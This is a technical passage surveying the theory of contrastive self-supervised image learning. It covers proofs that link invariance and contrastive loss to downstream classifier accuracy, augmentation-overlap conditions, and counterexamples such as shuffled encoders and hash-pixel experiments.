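Finally, there is little direct evidence that large networks trained on photographs come near the optimum. Johnson and colleagues tried to extract eigenfunctions from a pretrained SimCLR model, but numerical errors overwhelmed the calculation. They then trained a variant of SimCLR on ImageNet with the spectral loss and output vectors that all had the same squared length, which the optimiser could adjust. Components with larger eigenvalues tended to have smaller discrepancies, as they should, but the relation was irregular and had the wrong slope. Johnson and colleagues judged the learned kernel a poor approximation of $K_+$. Part of the cause is that the eigenvalues of such a kernel add up to the squared length of its output vectors, and training became unstable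 when that reached about 90. If the 1,000 ImageNet classes were nearly separate in the augmentation graph, the true kernel would have about 1,000 eigenvalues close to 1, which would add up to far more than 90. The model nevertheless classified ImageNet about as accurately as HaoChen and colleagues' model.

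## Proofs that link invariance to downstream accuracy

Contrastive training pulls together the views of one image, but a classifier needs different images of the same class to be near each other, or at least on the same side of a boundary. An encoder could map all views of each photograph to a single point and still scatter the photographs of dogs across the whole sphere. Every proof that a low contrastive loss leads to a good classifier therefore includes an assumption that connects different images of a class, and the proofs differ mainly in that assumption.

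Most of these proofs also replace the linear probe with a simpler classifier, the mean classifier. For each class $k$, it stores the average representation $\mu_k$ of the class's views. It assigns a view $x$ to the class with the largest dot product $f(x)\cdot\mu_k$, where $f$ is the encoder. A linear probe can also use the averages $\mu_k$ as its weights, so the best probe's loss is no higher than the mean classifier's.

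### Views that are independent given the class

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019), Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues assumed that the data come from hidden classes and that a positive pair consists of two examples drawn independently from the same class. For photographs, this would mean, for example, two unrelated pictures of dogs rather than two crops of the same picture.

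The proof is short when there is only one negative. The loss for a view $x$, its partner $x^+$ and a negative $x^-$ is $\ell\big(f(x)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)$. Here $\ell$ is a convex function that falls as its argument rises, such as the logistic loss, scaled so that $\ell(0)=1$. For a convex function, the average of the values is never below the value at the average. Replacing $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ by their averages can therefore only lower the loss, and under the independence assumption those averages are the class means. What remains is the mean classifier's loss on the task of telling the class of $x$ from the class of the negative. If the two classes happen to coincide, the argument of $\ell$ is zero and the loss is 1. With $q$ for the probability of that coincidence,

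$$L_{\text{contr}} \ge q + (1-q)\,L_{\text{class}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{\text{class}} \le \frac{L_{\text{contr}}-q}{1-q}.$$

With ten equally common classes, $q$ is 0.1, and a contrastive loss of 0.3 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.22.

The proof needs independence at the step where it replaces the partner's average representation with the class mean. Suppose $x$ shows a greyhound on grass. If the partner is a dog image drawn independently of $x$, its average representation is the mean over all dog images. The proof breaks down when the partner is another crop of the same photograph, because the average is then over crops of that photograph.

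More negatives make collisions more likely. With ten classes and 50 negatives, at least one negative shares the class of $x$ in 99.5% of cases. When this bound is extended to many negatives, it gets worse as their number grows. In practice, however, SimCLR benefits from large batches, which provide more negatives.

Zhang and colleagues resolved the conflict for InfoNCE. They write the contrastive loss with $M$ negatives, leaving the partner out of the denominator and setting the temperature to 1, and compare it with the mean classifier's cross-entropy over $K$ equally common classes:

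$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\log \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)},$$

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot \mu_y\big] + \mathbb{E}\log \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K e^{f(x)\cdot \mu_k}.$$

Here $y$ is the class of $x$. Dividing by $M$ and $K$ only shifts each loss by a constant, and it makes the two comparable. Under conditional independence the terms on the left are equal, by the averaging argument above. The logarithmic terms are nearly equal when $M$ is large, because random negatives are a random sample of the classes. Negatives from the class of $x$ do no harm here, since the classifier's sum also contains the correct class. The result is

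$$L_{\text{class}} \le L_{\text{contr}} + \frac{e}{\sqrt M},$$

and the extra term is about 0.04 for 4,096 negatives. Zhang and colleagues compared this with earlier bounds on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. As $M$ grows, the earlier bounds either blow up or level off with a fixed surplus. One of them, by Bao and colleagues in 2022, exceeds the contrastive loss by 0.87 however many negatives there are.

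All these results still require views that are independent given the class. Two crops of the same photograph are not, because they share the animal, the lighting and the background. The 2022 survey *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* describes relaxing this assumption as the main concern of the theory. HaoChen and colleagues note that the views are independent given the original image, but that an image is too complex a hidden variable for the earlier theorems to be useful.

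*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) partly defends the independence assumption as plausible for fine-grained hidden classes, such as a specific type of car. But finer classes weaken the conclusion. If each image is its own class, independence holds exactly, and the theorem guarantees only that a classifier can tell the images apart.

The assumption that views are independent given the class is demanding, as the eigenfunctions of the previous section show. Under it, every function that averages to zero within each class has eigenvalue 0, so a view gives no information about its partner beyond the class. The colour function in the cat-and-dog example has eigenvalue 0.1, so even that toy example violates it.

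### A graph that is dense within classes and sparse between them

HaoChen and colleagues replaced independence with a condition on the augmentation graph, whose nodes are views. Two numbers describe it.

The number $\alpha$ is the error rate of the best classifier that predicts an image's class from a single view. In the cat-and-dog example, 20% of images produce one cat view and one dog view. This classifier is wrong on half of the views of those images, so $\alpha = 0.1$.

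The number $\rho$ measures how hard the clusters of views are to split. The conductance of a set $S$ of views is the probability that the positive partner of a random view in $S$ lies outside $S$. For the set of cat views it is 0.1. Divide all views into $m+1$ sets so that the largest conductance among the sets is as small as possible. This largest conductance is $\rho_{m+1}$. If the graph has $m$ natural clusters, any division into $m+1$ sets has to split one of them, so $\rho_{m+1}$ is large if the clusters are hard to split. Dividing the views into cats and dogs gives $\rho_2=0.1$. A division into three sets has to separate, say, the warm cat view from the cool one. Each of those two views then has a partner outside its own set half of the time, so $\rho_3=0.5$.

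Writing $\rho$ for $\rho_{m+1}$, the theorem states that if the encoder minimises the spectral contrastive loss over the whole population and has more than $2m$ outputs, the error rate of the best linear probe is at most of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. (The probe's prediction for an image is a vote over all its views.)

The proof needs only a few steps beyond the results of Johnson and colleagues. The best guess at the label from one view, coded as 0 or 1, is wrong for a fraction $\alpha$ of views, so their inequality limits its positive-pair discrepancy to $2\alpha$. By their minimax theorem, some weighted sum of the encoder's outputs then matches the guess with a mean squared error of at most

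$$\frac{2\alpha}{2(1-\lambda_{d+1})} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\lambda_{d+1}},$$

where $\lambda_{d+1}$ is the largest eigenvalue that the representation leaves out. Rounding the sum at one half gives the wrong answer only where it is off by at least one half, that is, where the squared error is at least a quarter. The rounded classifier therefore disagrees with the guess on at most four times this fraction of views.

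The last step relates the eigenvalue to the structure of the graph. A version of Cheeger's inequality, a standard result in graph theory, implies that $1-\lambda_{2m}$ is at least a constant times $\rho^2/\log m$. A graph that cannot be divided into more than $m$ weakly connected pieces therefore has fewer than about $2m$ eigenvalues close to 1, and an encoder with more outputs than that leaves out only functions that change a lot between views.

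The bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is much smaller than $\rho^2$. Ignoring constants, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\rho=0.1$ give an error of 10%, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.01 gives 100%. HaoChen and colleagues argue, without measuring either quantity, that $\alpha$ should be exponentially small for natural images, while $\rho$ should shrink only polynomially with the dimension of the data. Their reason for expecting a small $\alpha$ is that cropping and noise can hardly turn a husky and a Birman cat into the same picture. However, a crop that contains only lawn could come from a photograph of a dog or a cow, and every such crop adds to $\alpha$.

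The condition allows a class to consist of several disconnected clusters, such as one for each breed of dog, and the downstream task may group the clusters into classes in any way. More clusters require a representation with more dimensions, because each cluster adds an eigenvalue close to 1.

HaoChen and colleagues also bounded both numbers for data drawn from smoothly deformed Gaussian clouds in $n$ dimensions, with augmentation that adds a little noise. The error goes to zero as $n$ grows, even when the noise is far smaller than the typical distance between members of a cloud. Weak augmentation is therefore enough in principle, given unlimited unlabelled data, because a continuous path of intermediate points within the cloud connects any two members.

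### A core of images with nearly identical views

*Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses a condition that applies to ordinary losses such as InfoNCE. The paper defines the augmented distance between two images as the smallest pixel distance between any view of one and any view of the other. Photos of two dogs in front of different backgrounds are far apart as whole pictures, but crops of the dogs' heads may nearly match.

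An augmentation is a $(\sigma,\delta)$-augmentation if every class has a main part that contains at least a fraction $\sigma$ of its images, and any two images in that part have an augmented distance of at most $\delta$. Huang and colleagues call the augmented data sharply concentrated when $\sigma$ is large and $\delta$ is small. They assume that images of different classes never share a view.

Let $R_\varepsilon$ be the fraction of images that have two views more than $\varepsilon$ apart in the representation. If the class means are far enough apart, the error rate of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean is at most

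$$(1-\sigma) + R_\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses the most similar views of two images to bound the distance between the images' representations. If both images are in the main part of a class and have closely aligned views, every view of each image is within $\varepsilon$, in representation space, of that image's view in the most similar pair. The two views in that pair are at most $\delta$ apart in pixel distance, so if the encoder changes by at most $L$ per unit of pixel distance, their representations are at most $L\delta$ apart. The representations of the two images are thus at most $2\varepsilon+L\delta$ apart. All such images are therefore close to their class mean in representation space. If no other class mean is too near, the classifier labels them correctly and can misclassify only images that are outside the main part or have poorly aligned views.

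The bound thus depends on alignment (a small $R_\varepsilon$), on what Huang and colleagues call divergence (class means that are far apart), and on concentration. Training can improve alignment and divergence, but the choice of augmentations fixes the concentration in advance. For representations of length 1, the divergence condition is

$$\mu_k\cdot\mu_\ell < 1 - s - \sqrt{2s} - \tfrac12\Delta, \qquad s = 2(1-\sigma)+\frac{R_\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}+\sigma(L\delta+2\varepsilon),$$

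for every pair of classes, where $p_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest class and $\Delta$ is 1 minus the smallest squared length of a class mean.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.99$, $R_\varepsilon=0.001$ and $L\delta+2\varepsilon=0.1$. With ten equal classes, $s$ is about 0.13, so the dot products between class means must stay below about 0.36 minus $\Delta/2$. This is achievable, and the error is then at most 1.1%. With 1,000 equal classes, $R_\varepsilon/p_{\min}$ alone is 1, and the dot products would have to be below −1.6. Vectors of length 1 or less cannot have dot products below −1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

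This proof depends on pixel-level smoothness through the constant $L$, although the invariance explanation does not otherwise need smoothness. Gupta and colleagues found that tiny pixel changes can greatly reduce the accuracy of contrastive networks, which suggests that $L$ is large. $L$ drops out only if images of a class share exactly the same view, so that $\delta=0$.

Another weak point is the link from training to $R_\varepsilon$. Training lowers the average distance between views, whereas $R_\varepsilon$ depends on the worst pair of views of each image. Huang and colleagues bound $R_\varepsilon$ by the square root of the average squared distance times a factor that grows exponentially with the number of continuous augmentation settings, such as brightness or blur. With four settings, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and an encoder and augmentations that change at unit rate, the factor exceeds $10^{15}$.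 The theorem shows that perfect alignment is sufficient, but it gives no guarantee for the imperfect alignment that real networks reach.

Huang and colleagues proved that InfoNCE promotes the required divergence, because lowering its negative term pushes the class means apart. They proved that lowering the loss of Barlow Twins, a method that makes the outputs uncorrelated instead of using negatives, also pushes them apart. The exponential in InfoNCE matters because a loss that only penalised the average dot product of negative pairs could reach its minimum with many classes crowded onto two opposite points.

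They also estimated the concentration for all ten pairs of five common augmentations on CIFAR-10 and trained SimCLR with each pair. Cropping combined with colour distortion left the smallest share of images outside the main part and gave the lowest error. Among the pairs that included cropping, those that left a smaller share outside also had lower error. This agreement covers only moderate augmentations. Adding an augmentation cannot increase the smallest distance between views, so concentration never gets worse by this definition, even if the added augmentation destroys the label. The assumption that classes never share a view rules that case out.

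### Chains of shared views

Zhang and colleagues extended their own 2022 paper with a still weaker condition on the images of a class. Their graph has images as nodes and links two images if the augmentations can turn both into the same view. For example, two cars may both yield a close-up of a tyre. The condition requires only that a chain of links connect any two images of a class, so not every pair has to share a view.

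Their theorem has three further ingredients. Training has brought the two views of every positive pair within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. The two views have different labels with probability at most $\alpha$, which here is a property of pairs and not of single views as in HaoChen and colleagues' theorem. Finally, $D$ is the length of the longest chain needed within any class. (It is unrelated to the discrepancy $D(f)$. Zhang and colleagues call it a radius, but their proof uses it as a chain length.) Then

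$$L_{\text{class}} \le L_{\text{contr}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

The bound $D\varepsilon$ comes from adding up the steps along a chain of images. A chain of four dog photographs, A, B, C and D, has length 4, counted in images. Any view of A is within $\varepsilon$ of the view that A shares with B, because both are views of A. That shared view is within $\varepsilon$ of the view that B shares with C, because both are views of B. The view that C shares with D is another step of at most $\varepsilon$, and any other view of D is one more. The representations of any view of A and any view of D are therefore at most $4\varepsilon$ apart, even though training never compared A with D.

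Every view therefore lies within $D\varepsilon$ of its class mean, so replacing the partner $f(x^+)$ with the class mean $\mu_y$ changes the loss by a bounded amount. Independence previously justified this step. Partners with a different label contribute the term in $\alpha$, and the finite number of negatives contributes $e/\sqrt M$, as before.

With chains of length 4, $\varepsilon=0.1$, labels that differ in 1% of positive pairs, and 4,096 negatives, the gap is $0.8+0.4+0.04$, or about 1.24. The contrastive loss cannot fall below −1, because the partner's dot product is at most 1 and the term for the negatives is at least 0 on average. Even an encoder that reached −1 would be guaranteed only a classification loss of at most 0.24. That is worse than an encoder that maps every image to the same point, which has a loss of 0 under both formulas.

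Part of this comes from loose constants. The distance from a partner to the class mean is at most $D\varepsilon$ if the labels agree, and a disagreement adds at most 2. Averaging these bounds directly, without first squaring the distances, gives a gap of $D\varepsilon+2\alpha+e/\sqrt M$, which is about 0.46 in the example. The guarantee is then better than chance, but it requires even the worst positive pair to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.995, and the gap grows in proportion to the length of the chains.

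A bound on the loss also does not translate directly into a bound on accuracy. If each of ten classes sits on a single point and the points are spread evenly over the sphere, the mean classifier is always right, but at temperature 1 it assigns only about 25% probability to the correct class. With the constant $\log K$ restored, its cross-entropy is 1.38, compared with 2.30 for guessing. HaoChen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the error rate itself.

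### How strong the augmentation should be

Stronger augmentation creates more links between images, including images of different classes. Zhang and colleagues analysed this in a simplified model, in which $N$ images of each class lie at random around a class centre and augmentation adds random noise of strength $r$. The distances between images determine the boundaries between the regimes.

| Strength of the noise | Overlap | Consequence |
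|---|---|---|
| Below the smallest distance between two images of a class | None | Every image is isolated, and the representation may be random with respect to class |
| Between the smallest and the largest such distance | Some pairs within a class | The class becomes connected at some point in this range |
| Above the largest such distance, but below half the smallest distance between class centres | All pairs within a class | Every class is fully connected, and classes stay separate |
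| Above half the smallest distance between class centres | Pairs from different classes too | Views no longer determine the label |

Zhang and colleagues' claim that classes are connected throughout the second regime cannot be right, because just above its lower end only the closest pair of images is linked. Their next theorem places the minimum augmentation strength for a connected class inside this regime. Overlap is sufficient from that strength until the classes start to merge.

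Such a window may not exist. If the images of a class are far apart compared with the distance between classes, noise strong enough to connect a class also mixes it with its neighbours. More data helps little, because the noise needed to connect a class depends on the number of images only through a $d$-th root, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, a thousand times as many images would lower the noise needed by less than half a percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that practical augmentations have to change the pixels strongly without changing the label, which cropping and colour shifts can do but random noise cannot.

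An experiment tested the pattern on two classes of points around opposite poles of a sphere. As the noise grew, accuracy rose and then fell to chance (50%). Accuracy peaked at $r=0.5$, where the longest chain within a class had length 2 and no link joined the classes.

Zhang and colleagues varied the size of random crops on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 25% with crops that kept at least 99% of the image, 75% with crops of 8% to 100%, and 29% with crops of 1–3%. They also estimated which images were linked, counting two images as linked if a pretrained network gave some of their views similar representations. With crops of 8% to 100%, 96.4% of the estimated links joined images of the same class. With crops of 1–3%, 87.6% joined images of different classes, close to the 90% that random links among ten classes would give. These estimates partly reflect what the pretrained network had learned to treat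 as similar.

Two later bounds contain the same trade-off. In *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), the bound on the classification loss consists of the contrastive loss, a penalty for negatives of the same class, and two distance terms. Stronger augmentation reduces one distance term by bringing different images closer together, but increases the other by widening the range of views of each image. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test loss for ordinary training with labels, using the largest change that an augmentation can make to an input. Increasing this maximum makes the model depend less on individual training examples but shifts the augmented data further from the original distribution.

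### What finite data adds

So far the contrastive loss has been an average over the whole population of images. HaoChen and colleagues extended their theorem to a finite training set by adding two terms to $\alpha/\rho^2$. One accounts for the limited number of unlabelled images and grows with the complexity of the network family. The other accounts for the limited number of labelled images and depends only on the size of the representation and the number of classes. Pretraining therefore saves labels because, at a fixed representation size, a more complex network family needs more unlabelled images but not more labelled ones.

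The amount of unlabelled data required grows with the sixth power of the number of clusters in the augmentation graph. With one cluster for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, that factor alone is $10^{18}$.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, studied how the gap between training and population loss depends on the number of negatives $m$ and positive pairs $n$. Bounds in the tradition of Arora and colleagues scale like $m/\sqrt n$, and later ones like $\log m/\sqrt n$, so both get worse with more negatives. Li and colleagues compare the training loss with an ideal loss that uses all possible negatives, which splits the error into a part from the limited number of pairs and a part from the limited number of negatives. The total error is of order $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$ if all pairs share the same negatives, and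 $1/m+1/\sqrt n$ in the supervised case, where labels mark the negatives and each pair has its own. Both of these new bounds improve with more negatives until the $1/\sqrt n$ term dominates.

They tested this with CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match photographs with their captions. They used $n$ = 6, 10 or 14 million pairs and varied the number of negatives from 1% to 100% of $n$. Performance on classification and on finding the right caption or image improved with more negatives, then levelled off at a number between $\sqrt n$ and $n$, closer to $n$. This roughly matches the bound for shared negatives.

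The bound explains the direction of the effect but is too loose to explain its size, because it contains the factor $e^{4B/\tau}$, where $B$ is the largest possible similarity and $\tau$ is the temperature. With unit vectors and SimCLR's temperature of 0.1, this factor is $e^{40}$, which is more than $10^{17}$.

### Whether the lowest contrastive loss gives the best classifier

Li and colleagues also object to the line of work that began with Arora and colleagues. They argue that a bound on the gap between the contrastive loss and the classification loss shows that if one is small, so is the other, but not that an encoder with the lowest possible contrastive loss leads to the lowest possible classification loss.

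Suppose, for example, that an encoder's contrastive and classification losses never differ by more than 0.1. Encoder A has a contrastive loss of −0.90 and a classification loss of −0.80, and encoder B has −0.88 and −0.95. Both are within the limit. Training selects A because its contrastive loss is lower, although B is better for classification. More unlabelled data would not change this.

With a two-sided gap of $G$, training can miss the best classification loss by at most $2G$. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is two-sided, and its gap vanishes if alignment is perfect, labels never change between views and the number of negatives is unlimited. But the comparison then covers only encoders with perfect alignment, and it still uses the mean classifier at temperature 1, whose loss stays well above zero even when every prediction is right.

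Li and colleagues ask for statistical consistency, which means that as the contrastive loss approaches its minimum, performance on the downstream task should approach the best that any method could achieve. They proved it for a ranking task in which the learner, given a view, has to score a true partner above a random negative. The measure $\mathcal E$ is the probability that it does. The best scoring rule orders candidates by the ratio of their probability as a partner to their probability as a negative. For random negatives this ratio is the positive-pair kernel. The minimisers of the contrastive loss recover this kernel up to a factor for each view, so they rank candidates in the best order.

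They also bounded the loss of performance away from the minimum. With the contrastive loss on the scale used above (theirs has an extra factor $\tau$),

$$\mathcal E^* - \mathcal E \le \sqrt{2\,(L_{\text{contr}} - L^*_{\text{contr}})},$$

where the stars mark the best possible values. An excess loss of 0.02 reduces the probability of a correct ranking by at most 0.2. An excess of 0.125 could reduce it by 0.5, enough to turn a perfect ranking into guessing.

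In augmentation-based training, an image's true partner is another view of the same image, so the theorem guarantees that the encoder becomes as good as possible at recognising views of the same photograph. If no two photographs share a view, then for a photograph of a dog, the ratio is zero for both another dog and a lorry, and an optimal ranking need not place the other dog higher. Consistency for class labels would require a further condition, such as chains of shared views. If labels define the positive pairs instead, the ranking does concern classes, but training then requires labels.

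### Test data that differ from the training data

All the guarantees above assume that the downstream images come from the same distribution as the pretraining images. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, relax this assumption in the framework of Arora and colleagues by allowing each class mean to move by up to $\epsilon$ between pretraining and the downstream task. The proof follows the same steps as before but adds a correction for the moved means. If representations have length at most $R$ and the loss $\ell$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, this correction is at most $2LR\epsilon$, so the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shift. For classes absent from pretraining, they measure how far the new class mean lies from the nearest weighted average of the old ones.

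The moved means define the classifier in this proof, but the examples it classifies still come from the pretraining classes, so the result does not cover a network applied to unfamiliar images. The proof also keeps the assumption that views are independent given the class. Augmentations therefore play no role in it, and it cannot show whether invariance to a particular crop or colour shift helps or hurts once the data change.

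## Counterexamples: invariant representations that fail

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, showed why bounds on downstream accuracy need something that links different images of the same class. Without such a link, a low contrastive loss and perfect invariance don't guarantee that a representation separates the classes. For any encoder, there is another that is at least as invariant and has a loss at least as low, but from which a linear probe can predict almost nothing about the label.

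### Swapping the images

Augmentations are disjoint if no two images can produce the same view. Suppose a dataset with disjoint augmentations contains 10,000 photographs of dogs and 10,000 of cats, and an encoder maps all views of each photograph to a single point on the sphere. The dogs lie in the northern hemisphere and the cats in the southern, so a linear probe separates them perfectly.

Suppose the points of 5,000 dog photographs are swapped with those of 5,000 cat photographs. All augmentations of a photograph still map to a single point, so the encoder is as invariant as before. The set of points is the same, so they are spread just as evenly and the InfoNCE loss does not change. But each hemisphere now holds as many dogs as cats, so the plane that used to separate them classifies only half of the photographs correctly.

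The trade is possible only because the augmentations are disjoint. If a close-up of fur could come from either of two dogs, it would still have only one representation. Moving one dog without the other would then separate the close-up from some of the views it is paired with and raise the loss.

A different plane might still do well after the swap. Saunshi and colleagues proved that for some swaps no plane does. Their lemma assumes $N$ equally likely inputs, half of them in each of two classes, disjoint augmentations, and an encoder with $d$ outputs, where $d$ is at most a constant times $N/\log N$. For every such encoder $f$ there is another encoder $\hat f$ with

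$$L_{\text{contr}}(\hat f) \le L_{\text{contr}}(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{err}(\hat f) \ge \frac12 - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right).$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the error rate of the best linear classifier on each image's average representation. The result covers both InfoNCE and the spectral loss.

The proof starts by replacing the representation of each view with the average over all views of the same image. Both losses are convex functions of the dot products, so this averaging cannot raise either loss. Each image is now represented by one point, and the loss weights all pairs of images equally, so permuting the points among the images leaves the loss unchanged.

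A counting argument shows that, for some reassignment, no linear classifier does clearly better than chance. Reassigning the points has the same effect as reassigning the labels, and there are $\binom{N}{N/2}$ ways to give each label to half of the points, which is nearly $2^N$. A linear classifier on $N$ fixed points in $d$ dimensions can produce only about $N^d$ different labellings. If $d$ is small compared with $N/\log N$, the labellings that agree with at least one of these on clearly more than half of the points still number far fewer than $2^N$.

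Some condition on $d$ is necessary. If the encoder has as many outputs as there are images, the points can be linearly independent, and a linear classifier can then reproduce any labels, whatever the assignment.

With the constants from the proof, the error rate for the worst assignment of 50,000 images is at least 38% with 128 outputs and at least 17% with 1,024. But $N$ counts all possible inputs, not only the training set, so for photographs in general the guaranteed error would be close to 50%. The same counting shows that with 50,000 images and 128 outputs, fewer than one assignment in $2^{1000}$ allows a linear classifier to get its error below 35%. If training picked at random among encoders that differ only in this assignment, it would practically never find a useful one.

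The averaging step does not work for SimCLR, whose representations have length 1, because the average of several points on a sphere lies inside it. For this case, Saunshi and colleagues assume that every image goes through the same random settings, such as crop positions and colour shifts, and that different settings always give different views of an image. The new encoder gives each view the representation that the old encoder gave to another image's view with the same settings. The loss and the positive-pair discrepancy stay exactly the same, and the average representations are swapped between images as before.

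The encoder in Zhang and colleagues' counterexample to alignment and uniformity fails in the same way. It maps all views of an image to one point and scatters the points of different images at random over the sphere. Alignment is perfect, and with enough images the points cover the sphere evenly, so InfoNCE reaches its minimum. However, every region of the sphere then contains all $K$ classes in nearly equal proportions, so a classifier's accuracy is at most $1/K$ plus an amount that vanishes as the number of images grows. This holds for any classifier, linear or not, whose regions do not depend on where the individual images lie. A flexible enough classifier could memorise the images, but the dimension condition of Saunshi and colleagues rules this out for linear probes.

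### Which guarantees this rules out

Suppose an upper bound on the probe's error depends only on the data, the augmentations, the labels, the size of the representation and the loss, and never increases when the loss falls. The bound must hold for the shuffled encoder, whose error is about one half. The original encoder's loss is at least as high, so its bound is also at least about one half. With disjoint augmentations, every such bound is therefore uninformative, even for an encoder that separates the classes perfectly.

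When augmentations are disjoint, the bounds of Arora et al., HaoChen et al. and Zhang et al. remain correct, but their assumptions fail or their right-hand sides blow up. The bound of HaoChen et al., for example, blows up because $N$ eigenvalues equal 1 and a representation with fewer than $N$ outputs has to leave some out.

In this setting, the first two claims of the invariance explanation hold perfectly. Training can reach complete invariance, and every label is invariant because a view that identifies its image also identifies the image's label. However, the explanation is wrong that these two facts account for the probe's accuracy.

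The lemma does not affect guarantees for augmentations that overlap enough. It also does not affect bounds that take the network family or the training algorithm into account, since the family may contain no network that can compute the shuffled encoder. The lemma proves that such an encoder exists but does not show how often training finds one. More unlabelled data would not rule out such an encoder, because the lemma concerns the population loss.

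A little overlap improves matters less than one might hope. Let $\eta$ be the error rate of the best possible guess at which image a view came from. Saunshi and colleagues proved that

$$1-\lambda_{d+1} \le \frac{2\eta}{1-d/N},$$

where $\lambda_{d+1}$ is again the largest eigenvalue left out. If $\eta$ is 0.5% and $d$ is much smaller than $N$, this eigenvalue is at least 0.99. For an encoder that has not reached the minimum, HaoChen and colleagues' bound contains the excess loss divided by the square of an eigenvalue gap, and that gap is now at most 0.01. Ignoring constants, training would have to come within 0.0001 of the lowest possible loss for the bound to say anything.

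The bound can still be useful at the exact minimum, where it is of order $\alpha/(1-\lambda_{d+1})$. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate of the best guess at the label from one view. Guessing the image also gives the label, so $\alpha$ is never larger than $\eta$. The bound can be useful only if $\alpha$ is much smaller than $\eta$, which means that for the few views that could have come from more than one image, the possible images nearly always belong to the same class.

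### The hypercube example

Saunshi and colleagues built a small example in which good and bad encoders are easy to tell apart. Each input is a list of 50 entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten. The augmentation leaves those ten alone and multiplies the other 40 by a single random number between 0 and 1. It seems ideal because it changes only entries that are irrelevant to the label, but it is also disjoint, meaning that no two inputs share a view, because the signs of a view's entries reveal the original input.

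An encoder that outputs the first ten entries is invariant and makes the label easy to read from its output. An encoder that outputs the signs of entries 11 to 20 is also invariant, because multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign. All 50 entries are independent coin flips, so the two encoders produce the same distribution of points and have the same contrastive loss, but the second encoder's output contains no information about the label.

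Saunshi and colleagues trained a linear encoder and a network with one hidden layer on 50,000 such inputs and tested a linear classifier on 12,500 others. They compared these with two encoders that reach the minimum loss, one perfect for the task and one spurious. The ranges for the trained encoders are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
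| Perfect | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 ± 0.001 | 74.1% ± 4.3 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 ± 0.002 | 89.5% ± 4.9 |
| Linear | 5.134 ± 0.002 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |

The linear encoder has the highest loss and by far the best accuracy of the trained encoders. It can only compute weighted sums of the entries, not their signs, so its output changes between views if it uses entry 11. That entry's correlation across a positive pair is the square of the random factor's mean divided by the mean of its square, which is $\tfrac14 / \tfrac13 = 0.75$. The first ten entries have a correlation of 1, so a linear encoder lowers its loss by relying on them. A two-layer network can approximate signs, so it can represent many more invariant functions, most of them useless for this label.

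Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, leaves the loss almost unchanged but raises accuracy by 15 points. Part of this gain may come from selection, since Saunshi and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths and chose the one with the best downstream accuracy. Even so, two runs with the same architecture and augmentations can reach nearly the same loss but differ widely in accuracy, and no bound based only on the loss and the augmentations can explain the difference.

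### Whether a view reveals its source image

How much this matters in practice depends on how close real augmentations are to being disjoint. Saunshi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to identify which of the 5,000 training images in a single class a view came from. Its accuracy on new views of the same images averaged more than 99.5% over the ten classes, compared with 0.02% for guessing. This held for the full set of SimCLR augmentations and for three variants.

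The test shows that the views of 5,000 images of the same class hardly overlap. It is less informative about the population of all natural images, where HaoChen and colleagues expect chains of similar images to connect a class, because the network only has to choose among 5,000 candidates and is never shown the images in between. The crops were also fairly mild, since each kept at least 30% of the image, compared with as little as 8% in Zhang and colleagues' best setting. An accuracy of 99.5% is also compatible with Zhang and colleagues' chains of shared views, because their theorem sets no minimum on how often those views occur, although it requires close alignment even for the rare ones.

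*How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?* (2023) cites the lack of overlap and the neglect of inductive bias as reasons to study how the network affects clustering and classification. *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023), which studies data made of linked nodes, adds that overlap and alignment conflict because overlap requires strong augmentation, which makes the views harder to align. Contrastive learning may therefore succeed for some reason other than overlapping views gathering a class together.

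### Hash pixels and training against the labels

Saunshi and colleagues also made the augmentations exactly disjoint and compared how different architectures behaved. They computed a practically unique 128-bit hash of each original CIFAR-10 image and wrote it into 16 of the 1,024 pixels of every view of that image. All views of an image therefore share a hash that views of other images don't have. The images look almost unchanged to a person.

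They trained a ResNet-18, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and an MLP-Mixer on these images with SimCLR's loss. The ViT and the MLP-Mixer, which process an image as a set of small patches, reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet's loss stayed far from its minimum, and the ResNet classified as well as it did without the codes.

Overfitting to the training images cannot explain these failures, because Saunshi and colleagues measured both the loss and the accuracy on unseen images. The ViT and the MLP-Mixer learned to compare codes, which works on any new image and solves the contrastive task almost perfectly. The ResNet's success shows that contrastive learning can work without any strict overlap between views of different images. Resemblance between those views may still matter, because they overlap exactly as much as before for an encoder that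 ignores the 16 pixels.

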